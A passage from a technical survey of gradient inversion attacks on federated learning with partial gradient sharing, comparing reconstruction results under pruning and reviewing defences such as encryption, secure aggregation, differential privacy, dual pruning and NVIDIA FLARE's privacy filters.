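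Huang and colleagues deliberately helped the attacker by giving it the labels and the average and spread of the values inside each layer for the private batch. Some networks use these statistics to rescale the values. Without the statistics, the attacker recovered less detail from 16 small images and failed completely on one large photo. Small networks often don't rescale values this way, so an attacker on networks like those of 2015 might not need the statistics.

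#### Learning to undo the pruning

Wu and colleagues replaced the search with a trained network. The server knows the shared parameters and the rule for choosing entries, so it can compute gradients for its own images, prune them as a participant would, and train a network to reconstruct the images from the pruned gradients. The server doesn't have to design an objective for each defence, because the training examples already include the defence's effects. For batches, the training error is the difference between the network's outputs and the true images in whichever order fits best.

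They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 99% of the entries removed, against two search attacks. One search attack favours smooth images, and the other uses an image generator to produce its guesses. Both compared only the entries that the server received, so they had the corrected objective. The table shows the mean squared error per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, for full gradients and then for pruned ones:

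| Network and batch | Smooth-image search | Search with generator | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 1 image | 0.022 → 0.138 | 0.001 → 0.043 | 0.004 → 0.029 |
| LeNet, 4 images | 0.105 → 0.169 | 0.009 → 0.180 | 0.015 → 0.031 |
| ResNet-20, 1 image | 0.120 → 0.171 | 0.062 → 0.238 | 0.018 → 0.023 |
| ResNet-20, 4 images | 0.125 → 0.195 | 0.086 → 0.231 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

Ignoring the gradient and always guessing the average colour of CIFAR-10 images would score about 0.06 (lower is better). With pruning, the smooth-image search did worse in every row, even with the corrected objective. The trained network scored between 0.023 and 0.038, so it extracted information from the pruned gradients.

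The most striking result is for LeNet, which has about 15,000 parameters, so 1% of its gradient is only about 150 numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, but the trained network could still rebuild rough versions by using patterns it had learned from other images. These were far from exact copies, with an LPIPS score of 0.472, about the same as the generator search's 0.474.

The attack depends on having data similar to the training data. It did nearly as well with 5,000 images as with 50,000, and even with 500 it beat both search attacks on pruned gradients. It did badly with images from entirely different classes until Wu and colleagues added artificial images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail. This brought its score on pruned LeNet gradients to 0.045, about the same as the generator search's 0.043.

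The tests were easier than an attack on DSSGD in two ways. First, the four-image tests pruned each image's gradient separately before summing them, so the server could receive up to four times as many entries as it would from one participant that pruned the gradient of its whole batch. Second, each trained network works for only one version of the shared model, so an attacker on DSSGD would have to train a new network for every version it wanted to attack. Wu and colleagues trained each network for about an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

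#### Searching in a smaller space

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, kept the search but reduced the number of unknowns. Their photos had 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 values each. The attacker searches for a version a quarter as wide and high, which has 3,072 values, and enlarges it before computing each gradient. When the search ends, a second network, trained on public photos, sharpens the blurry result.

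Yue and colleagues reconstructed recognisable photos from the largest 5% of a client's update, after the client had trained on a batch of 16 photos for five epochs. They argue that nobody should treat privacy as a by-product of compression. They show these sparse-update results as pictures and give no separate score for them. With full updates, the two changes together improved LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2.

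This test is closer to DSSGD than the others because the client sent an update from several rounds of local training. But it used only 16 photos, far fewer than the 600 or 1,000 images that a participant held in 2015. The sharpening network also adds plausible detail that may not be true. In a variant that replaces the blurry result with a realistic image from a generator, Yue and colleagues could not identify people from the faces. A blurry reconstruction can still reveal the subject of a photo, such as a dog, but a clinic's records are sensitive mainly when the attacker can tell whose they are.

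Other attacks combine knowledge of what images look like with an objective adapted to the defence. *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage* (2022) uses an image generator and separate objectives for noise, clipping and compression. The attack recovered high-resolution images, including faces, under all three defences, while earlier attacks failed.

In *Fast Generation-Based Gradient Leakage Attacks against Highly Compressed Gradients*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023) train a generator in advance to turn the output of a network's convolutional layers back into images. During the attack, they work out that output from the compressed gradient and pass it to the generator, which rebuilds a mini-batch in a few milliseconds. At that speed, a server could attack all participants in every round.

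These results show that the 2019 threshold measured only how pruning affected one attack, but they do not show that an attacker can invert a DSSGD upload. The largest batches had 32 images in Huang and colleagues' tests, 16 in Yue and colleagues' and four in Wu and colleagues', and only Yue and colleagues' client trained for more than one step. Pruning also reduced the quality of most reconstructions, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that compression makes images harder to rebuild. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), who study attacks in realistic settings, note that how well federated learning protects data is still hotly debated.

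### Calculating the input exactly

Some recent attacks calculate inputs instead of searching for them. Eltaras and colleagues' attack on convolutional networks does this from full gradients. *ARES* (2026) also recovers activations, the values that units pass to the next layer.

An attacker who receives only part of a gradient could calculate the missing slopes if the batch is small. With eight digits in a batch, the MNIST MLP's first layer has 131,072 weight slopes, but only 8 × (1,024 + 128) = 9,216 numbers determine them, namely the pixels of the eight images and the error signals of the 128 units for each image. A random 10% of the slopes is about 13,100, or about 13 per pixel. This is in principle enough to reconstruct the rest, since the attacker needs at least eight slopes for each pixel.

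This shortcut fails after a DSSGD epoch. With 600 images, the same 131,072 gradient entries depend on about 691,000 numbers, so the known entries no longer determine the missing ones. The largest-values rule would also leave most dark pixels with too few entries.

Long local training also makes it harder for the attacker to check a reconstructed image by comparing gradients. After a single step, even 1,000 matching numbers would be strong evidence that the image is correct, though two inputs can share a gradient, as in the toy model. After an epoch, an attacker who has guessed one of 600 images correctly cannot confirm it this way, because the other 599 also contributed to the update. This strengthens Domingo-Ferrer's objection that attackers usually cannot verify their reconstructions.

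### Language models and shared adapters

Text is easier to pin down than images because every word comes from a fixed list. Wu and colleagues tested their trained network on two language models based on the transformer design, which most current language models use. The participants did not train or send the embedding table, so the server could not simply read off which words had occurred. The server received the gradient of one sentence at a time, in full or with 99% of the entries removed:

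| Model and attack | Words recovered, full gradient | Words recovered, 1% of entries |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, search | 8% | 6% |
| BERT, trained network | 62% | 59% |
| Small model, search | 74% | 34% |
| Small model, trained network | 90% | 71% |
| Small model, network trained on random words | 91% | 86% |

For BERT, removing 99% of the gradient entries barely affected the trained network. The sentence "the weights made the rope stretch over the pulley" was reconstructed as "the weights kept the rope stretched broke the pulley". Other reconstructed sentences were garbled, with common words such as "the" filling the gaps.

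These results are less surprising given the size of the models. BERT has about 86 million parameters outside the embedding table, so 1% of its gradient is 860,000 numbers for a single short sentence. A percentage that seems strict for a 2015 digit network leaves far more numbers per input in a language model. The network trained on random words needed only word frequencies from ordinary text, which anyone can look up, and it did better on the small model than the network trained on real sentences.

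Participants who adapt a large language model to their own text often train and share only adapters. An adapter adds a small correction to a layer whose original weights stay fixed. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes

z = W·x + B·A·x

where W holds the fixed weights. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 128 units has 131,072 weights, while an adapter of width 8 has 8 × 1,024 + 128 × 8 = 9,216 parameters. Sharing the adapter therefore means sending 7% as many numbers as the full layer has, about the fraction a DSSGD participant might send.

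For a single input x with error signals δ, the slopes for the adapter are

∂E/∂A = Bᵀ·δ·xᵀ and ∂E/∂B = δ·(A·x)ᵀ

Every row of the first matrix is a multiple of x, so a participant that shares its whole adapter gradient after one input can send eight complete copies of x, each at a different scale. At the same upload rate, a DSSGD participant that sent a random 7% of the full layer's gradient values would scatter them over all the pixels and units, and the attacker would have to piece x together from fragments.

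Training usually starts with B at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero on the first step. On that step, the attacker gets only the gradient for B, which reveals eight weighted sums of the 1,024 input values. Copies of the input x appear in A's gradient once B has changed. With several inputs in the batch, each row of A's gradient becomes a mixture of them, and this kind of calculation cannot separate more than eight inputs from eight rows. Keeping only 1% of the adapter's gradient values would leave about 92 numbers, too few to contain even one complete copy of x.

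## Protections added to selective sharing

Partial sharing can still leak private information to the server, which sees every upload, and to the other participants, who see the shared model. Most later protections guard against only one of the two.

### Encrypting the uploads

Shokri and Shmatikov presented selective sharing as a way to protect privacy with much less overhead than cryptography. Phong and colleagues showed that the shared entries can reveal pixels, then added additively homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add numbers that it cannot read. In Paillier's version, for example, the server multiplies an encrypted −0.10 by an encrypted −0.08, and the product decrypts to −0.18. Only the participants can decrypt, so the server learns nothing from the uploads. The model is as accurate as one trained normally on the pooled data.

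Phong and colleagues call the extra work tolerable. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites much higher overhead for homomorphic encryption in general, with 10 to 100 times the traffic and a similar increase in computation.

Encrypting a partial upload also leaves the positions of the shared entries visible, because the server must match each encrypted value to its parameter. These positions alone can reveal which classes a participant holds. A participant can hide them by encrypting a zero for every entry it withholds, but then it sends as many values as a full update contains.

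The scheme also fails if one participant helps the server. Phong and Phuong point out that participants can decrypt the shared parameters, so the pair can recover another participant's upload by subtracting the parameters before it from the parameters after it.

Phong and Phuong's own system uses ordinary encryption, which takes much less computation. The participants share a key that the server doesn't have. One participant trains, encrypts all its weights and uploads them, and the server passes them on to the next. Each upload replaces the last one, so the server doesn't have to add encrypted values together. On MNIST, training took less than three times as long as plain SGD, and for larger networks the encryption added very little time. The participants can also connect directly to each other without a server, which takes 190 connections for 20 participants.

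This scheme is DSSGD in round robin with a 100% upload rate, plus encryption. It therefore has the same accuracy as ordinary SGD, but it is as vulnerable to other participants as DSSGD is. If the server picks the next of L participants at random, there is a 1 in L − 1 chance that it picks the one who trained just before the current one. That participant then knows the weights before and after the current participant's turn, and so knows the complete update. Calculating the training data from those weights may be hard, but an attacker doesn't need to do that to find out whether the photos show a certain person. Melis and colleagues sometimes succeeded at this with updates that covered all of a participant's data.

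### Adding up uploads in secret

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the uploads. In the usual design, each pair of participants agrees on random numbers, called masks, that one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B from the earlier worked round upload at the same time. A's change to parameter 2 is −0.10 and B's is −0.08. With a mask of 5, A sends 4.90 and B sends −5.08. Neither number alone reveals the change behind it, but they add up to −0.18, the sum of the two changes.

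The masks cancel only if both participants send the same entries. A also selected parameter 5, but B did not. If A sends its 0.06 with a mask of 3, the server receives 3.06 and cannot cancel the 3. The server could request the mask, but removing it would expose A's value. Ergün and colleagues found that this happens with most entries, since users rarely select the same ones.

Participants can first find every position that at least one of them wants to send, then all send masked values for those positions. *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) gives several protocols for this. In one, each participant lists a 1 for every position it selected and a 0 elsewhere, and the participants add their lists securely. The sum shows how many participants chose each position but not which ones. With only two participants, however, each can subtract its own list from the sum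 to get the other's. A variant replaces the 1s with random numbers, which hides the counts but occasionally misses a position. In a third, more efficient protocol, one server sees every participant's list.

The combined list of positions also grows quickly with the number of participants. At an upload rate of 1%, 90 participants choosing positions at random would together cover about 60% of the network, so each would have to send 60% of its entries instead of 1%. The group can avoid this by agreeing in advance on positions chosen either at random or from public data. Choosing them at random reduces accuracy, and Xu and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that suitable public data is available.

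Xu and colleagues' system, Clover, lets clients select different entries. Each client splits its values and a scrambled version of their positions into random-looking pieces and sends them to three servers, run by organisations that must not pool what they receive. The servers jointly unscramble the pieces and add them up without any server seeing a client's values or positions. For 100 clients that each sent 1% of 100,000 entries, Clover needed up to 12,041 times less server computation than a general-purpose method. Guarding against a server that tampers with the calculation made it at most 3.67 times slower. *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) removes the servers. Each user shuffles its positions with a private random permutation and masks its values, and the scheme stays private if no more than a set number of users collude.

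Hiding individual uploads does little to stop attacks that need only their sum. A participant in DSSGD saw only the sum and could still infer properties of photos in groups of up to about a dozen.

A malicious server can also recover individual clients' gradients from the sum. *ARES* describes LOKI, a 2024 attack in which the server sends each client a model with different filters set to zero. Weights that take input from a zeroed filter have zero gradient. If each client's non-zero gradients fall in a different block of the network, the sum contains the clients' gradients side by side. *ARES* presents a newer attack that needs no change to the network's design, and reports that it still worked against secure aggregation, added noise and sparsification.

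### Noise that hides a whole participant

Participant-level differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a participant's entire dataset, so it covers all four kinds of inference, including inference of facts that many of the participant's records share.

The limit also covers Alice's face if only one participant has photos of her. The finished model must behave almost as it would have if that participant had never joined, so it can't have learned to recognise Alice, and a generator trained against it can't produce images of her. For the same reason, a group that wants a model that recognises Alice can't use this protection.

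Melis and colleagues tried a scheme in which each participant trains locally and clips its whole update to a maximum length S. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σS is added to every entry of the sum of the updates. The scheme had worked with thousands of users, but their gender classifier, which had at most 30 participants, failed to train.

A rough calculation shows why numbers matter so much. Take the 2015 MNIST convolutional network, with 105,506 parameters, and suppose that everyone takes part in all 80 rounds. Keeping the total ε at 8, with δ at one in 100,000, requires σ of about 6.2. After dividing by the number of participants n, the noise has a length of about

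6.2 · √105,506 · S / n ≈ 2,000 · S / n

The average update is at most S long. The noise is about 67 times S with 30 participants and two thirds of S with 3,000. Training can tolerate a good deal of random noise because it partly cancels from round to round, but the noise with 30 participants is hard to overcome.

If the server adds the noise, it sees every update first, so the noise protects only against participants and users of the finished model. Xu and colleagues describe a method in which each participant adds a small share of the noise and secure aggregation hides everything but the total. If thirty participants each add noise of σS/√30, the total has noise of σS. Participants then don't need to trust the server, but the method still needs many of them.

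A small group of clinics can protect individual patients instead of whole clinics. If thirty clinics have 600 patients each, each patient's record is hidden among 18,000. Wei and colleagues add noise to each example's gradient during local training, and reduce the noise as the gradients shrink. They criticise participant-level noise because it leaves the gradients of single examples exposed while a participant trains. That is a problem only if the attacker is on the participant's own machine, since noise that hides all of a participant's data in the uploads also hides each record. Record-level noise doesn't hide a participant's data as a whole, so it leaves property inference possible.

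### Withholding the largest entries

The 2015 rule sends the largest changes, but Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Gradient Pruning* that participants should withhold them. Their "dual gradient pruning" sorts each layer's entries by size, drops the largest 5% and the smallest 75%, and sends the remaining 20%.

One reason for adding protections is that the largest gradient entries reveal the label. In a classifier's last layer, the gradient entry for each class's bias is the probability the model gives that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first is correct, the entries are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The correct class's entry always has the largest absolute value, because it equals the negative of the sum of the others.

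Their other reason is that an attacker can learn more from the sent gradient the closer it is to the real one, and keeping the largest entries keeps it close. In the worked round, the 2015 rule picks A's changes of −0.15 and 0.06. A dual rule that drops the single largest entry would pick 0.06 and 0.04.

The dual selection makes the update less useful for training. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024) measures the first-order benefit of a pruned gradient as the sum of the squares of the entries it keeps. By that measure, before truncation, A's two largest entries provide 89% of the benefit of its full update, while the dual selection provides 18%.

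Xue and colleagues make up for this with error feedback. Without it their models did badly, and some failed to train at all. With it, ten users trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 almost as well as with full gradients. The scores in the first three rows are LPIPS (higher means better privacy):

| Attack | Full gradient | Largest 20% | Dual pruning, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search comparing directions | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.316 |
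| Search comparing distances | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.382 |
| Exact calculation, layer by layer | 0.001 | 0.379 | 0.375 |
| Model accuracy | 93.6% | 93.4% | 93.4% |

Both searches did far worse when the same number of entries was sent but the largest were left out. The exact calculation failed against either kind of pruning, as did an attack by a server that had planted an extra module in the model. The ordinary rule matched the protection of dual pruning only when it dropped more than 95% of the entries, which reduced accuracy.

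With error feedback, if A's update were the same every round, its withheld −0.15 would become −0.30, then −0.45, so it would always be the largest entry and never be sent. Real gradients vary, and the accuracy figures suggest that the problem is manageable. Xue and colleagues' proof of convergence assumes that the withheld part never grows to be nearly everything.

The theoretical support for pruning as a protection is weaker than the test results. The theory bounds the attacker's error using the distance between the real gradient and the pruned one, but that distance doesn't hinder an attacker who compares only the entries that were sent. *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* also points out that pruning involves no randomness, so exact reconstruction remains possible in theory whenever a participant sends more entries than the input has values.

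A stronger attack did get through. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, tested dual pruning against five attacks, including CI-Net, which uses a generative network. They scored the images by SSIM, where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean no resemblance:

| Defence | CI-Net, CIFAR-10 | CI-Net, chest X-rays | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, chest X-rays |
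|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Largest entries only | 0.85 | 0.36 | 89.7% | 86.1% |
| Dual pruning | 0.81 | 0.85 | 89.5% | 89.2% |
| Noise at right angles | 0.24 | 0.29 | 90.3% | 89.8% |

Dual pruning almost completely blocked three older attacks, which scored below 0.03 on both datasets, but CI-Net rebuilt recognisable chest X-rays. The ordinary rule protected X-rays better than dual pruning did, but produced a less accurate model. On larger photographs from ImageNet, dual pruning cut CI-Net's score from 0.65 to 0.05. Ren and Zhang chose networks known to be easy to invert, so the scores may overstate the danger for other networks.

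The last row is the paper's own method, which sends every entry but adds random noise at right angles to the gradient. The noise is about five times as long as the gradient, so the upload still points slightly in the gradient's direction, which may be enough for membership inference. If the gradient had a similarity of 0.05 to a candidate record's gradient, the upload's similarity would be about 0.01. In a network with 105,506 parameters, the noise randomly shifts that value by only about 0.003, so a server could still detect it, especially over many rounds.

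### Encrypting the largest entries

A participant can also encrypt the revealing entries and send the rest openly. The encrypted entries still reach the model, so training loses nothing, and the participant avoids the work of encrypting everything. Gu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to encrypt: the size of the gradient entry, the size of the parameter, the product of the two, and how much the entry changes when the input changes. They ran attacks on image classifiers and on the language models BERT and GPT-2. Encrypting the largest gradient entries needs no extra calculation and generally worked well against search attacks, but no rule was best against every attack.

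Encrypting the largest gradient entries reverses the 2015 selection, since a participant should hide the entries that DSSGD would upload. But the encryption hides only their values. Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker can tell which entries are encrypted, so the attacker knows the positions of the largest ones. Kato and colleagues worked out which classes a client held from those positions alone.

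Different participants also want to encrypt different entries, but homomorphic encryption needs everyone to encrypt the same ones. *SelectiveShield* (2025) has clients agree on a set of sensitive parameters to encrypt, and adds noise to less sensitive ones. Xue and colleagues similarly suggest saving bandwidth in dual pruning by having a randomly chosen user announce a list of positions from which everyone selects. They did not test what the list reveals about that user, and they note that the system fails if the user is malicious.

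### Combining selection with noise

Sparsity alone never gives differential privacy with a finite ε. Swapping one image slightly changes nearly every entry of an update, so if a participant sends even a few exact values, an upload possible with one dataset is impossible with the other. Picking the positions at random doesn't help, because the values still reveal which dataset was used.

When noise is added to the shared values, sharing fewer of them strengthens the guarantee, because each one uses part of the privacy budget. Selecting the largest entries uses more of the budget than picking at random, because the choice also uses some of it. If the participant adds noise to the full update before dropping entries, dropping them does not change ε.

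Xu and colleagues review two shortcomings of earlier schemes. In FedSel, each client privately picks one of its largest entries and adds so much noise to the value that accuracy drops substantially. Other schemes add too little noise to meet any formal privacy standard. In Clover, three servers each add noise to the hidden sum before anyone sees it. The model is about as accurate as one trained with the same kind of noise and no selection. Top-k therefore saves the clients bandwidth, and the privacy comes from the noise and the secret addition.

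Informal combinations of protections have had mixed results in tests. Outpost combines top-k pruning with noise that adapts during training. In Xue and colleagues' test, it scored 0.088 and 0.111 against the two searches, better than sending the largest 20% but much worse than dual pruning. In Ren and Zhang's test on CIFAR-10, CI-Net rebuilt images with an SSIM of 0.94 despite Outpost, and the model's accuracy fell to 62%.

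### Filters in current software

NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source toolkit for federated learning, still includes the 2015 selection rule as a filter called PercentilePrivacy, which NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy in FLARE* credits to Shokri and Shmatikov. The filter sets small changes to zero and truncates large ones before an update leaves the client.

The default settings of NVIDIA's percentile privacy filter are far from those of Shokri and Shmatikov's 2015 experiments. According to *Source code for nvflare.app_common.filters.percentile_privacy* (2021), the filter drops only the changes below the 10th percentile, so a client sends about 90% of its update. To copy a 10% upload rate, the user has to set the percentile to 90. The filter also truncates more loosely than Shokri and Shmatikov, who truncated at 0.001. It divides each change by the number of local training steps, truncates the result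 at 0.01 and multiplies back, so after 19 steps it leaves changes of up to 0.19 unaltered.

The filter adds no noise, so it provides no differential privacy. The documentation lists it under "Model Update DP" on its differential privacy page, but NVIDIA states no guarantee for it.

A second filter, SVTPrivacy, adds noise both when it selects entries and when it releases them, much as the noisy version of DSSGD does. Its default "epsilon" of 0.1 is less strict than it looks because, according to NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_common.filters.svt_privacy module*, it covers only the selection. By default, each released value adds another 0.1 to the total epsilon. With the MNIST convolutional network and the default upload of 10%, the released values add about 1,055 per round.

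An older version of the code, in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.app_common.filters.svt_privacy* (2021), also repeats the flaw in the 2015 pseudocode by truncating only after adding the noise. The default truncation limit is 0.00001 and the release noise has a scale of 0.0002. With these values, a change of 0.001 per step keeps its sign 99.7% of the time, compared with 52% if the code truncated first.

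NVIDIA's documentation acknowledges that the newer accounting adds up the privacy budget over rounds but covers only the filter, not the training as a whole, and that single-number parameters pass through without noise. For stronger protection of individual records, NVIDIA recommends DP-SGD during local training. It also describes combining noise with homomorphic encryption, secure aggregation or protected hardware.

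Hospitals, the users that Shokri and Shmatikov had in mind, have taken up the selection filter. *Source code for flip.nvflare.components.custom_percentile_privacy* (2026), from Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust and King's College London, copies the filter's calculation and default of 10 and adds a switch to turn it off. Published code doesn't show which settings a hospital uses, but a hospital that kept the defaults would withhold a tenth of each update.

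| Remedy | What it hides, and from whom | Main cost | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of uploads | Values, from the server | Much more traffic and computation | All inference by participants from the shared model; positions, if uploads are partial |
| Passing on encrypted weights | Everything, from the server | Participants train one at a time | Inference by participants, who may see a full update |
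| Secure aggregation | Single uploads, from the server | Fits badly with different selections | Inference from the sum; a server that sends altered models |
| Participant-level noise | Any one participant's data, from whoever sees the noisy results | Needs thousands of participants | The server, if it adds the noise itself |
| Dual pruning | Largest and smallest entries, from everyone | Depends on error feedback | Newer inversion attacks; no formal limit on any inference |
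| Encrypting the largest entries | The most revealing values, from the server | Participants must agree on a set | Positions; inference by participants |
| Top-k with secret addition and noise | Values and positions, from the servers; records, from users of the model | Three servers that do not collude | Properties shared by many records, if the noise is record-level |
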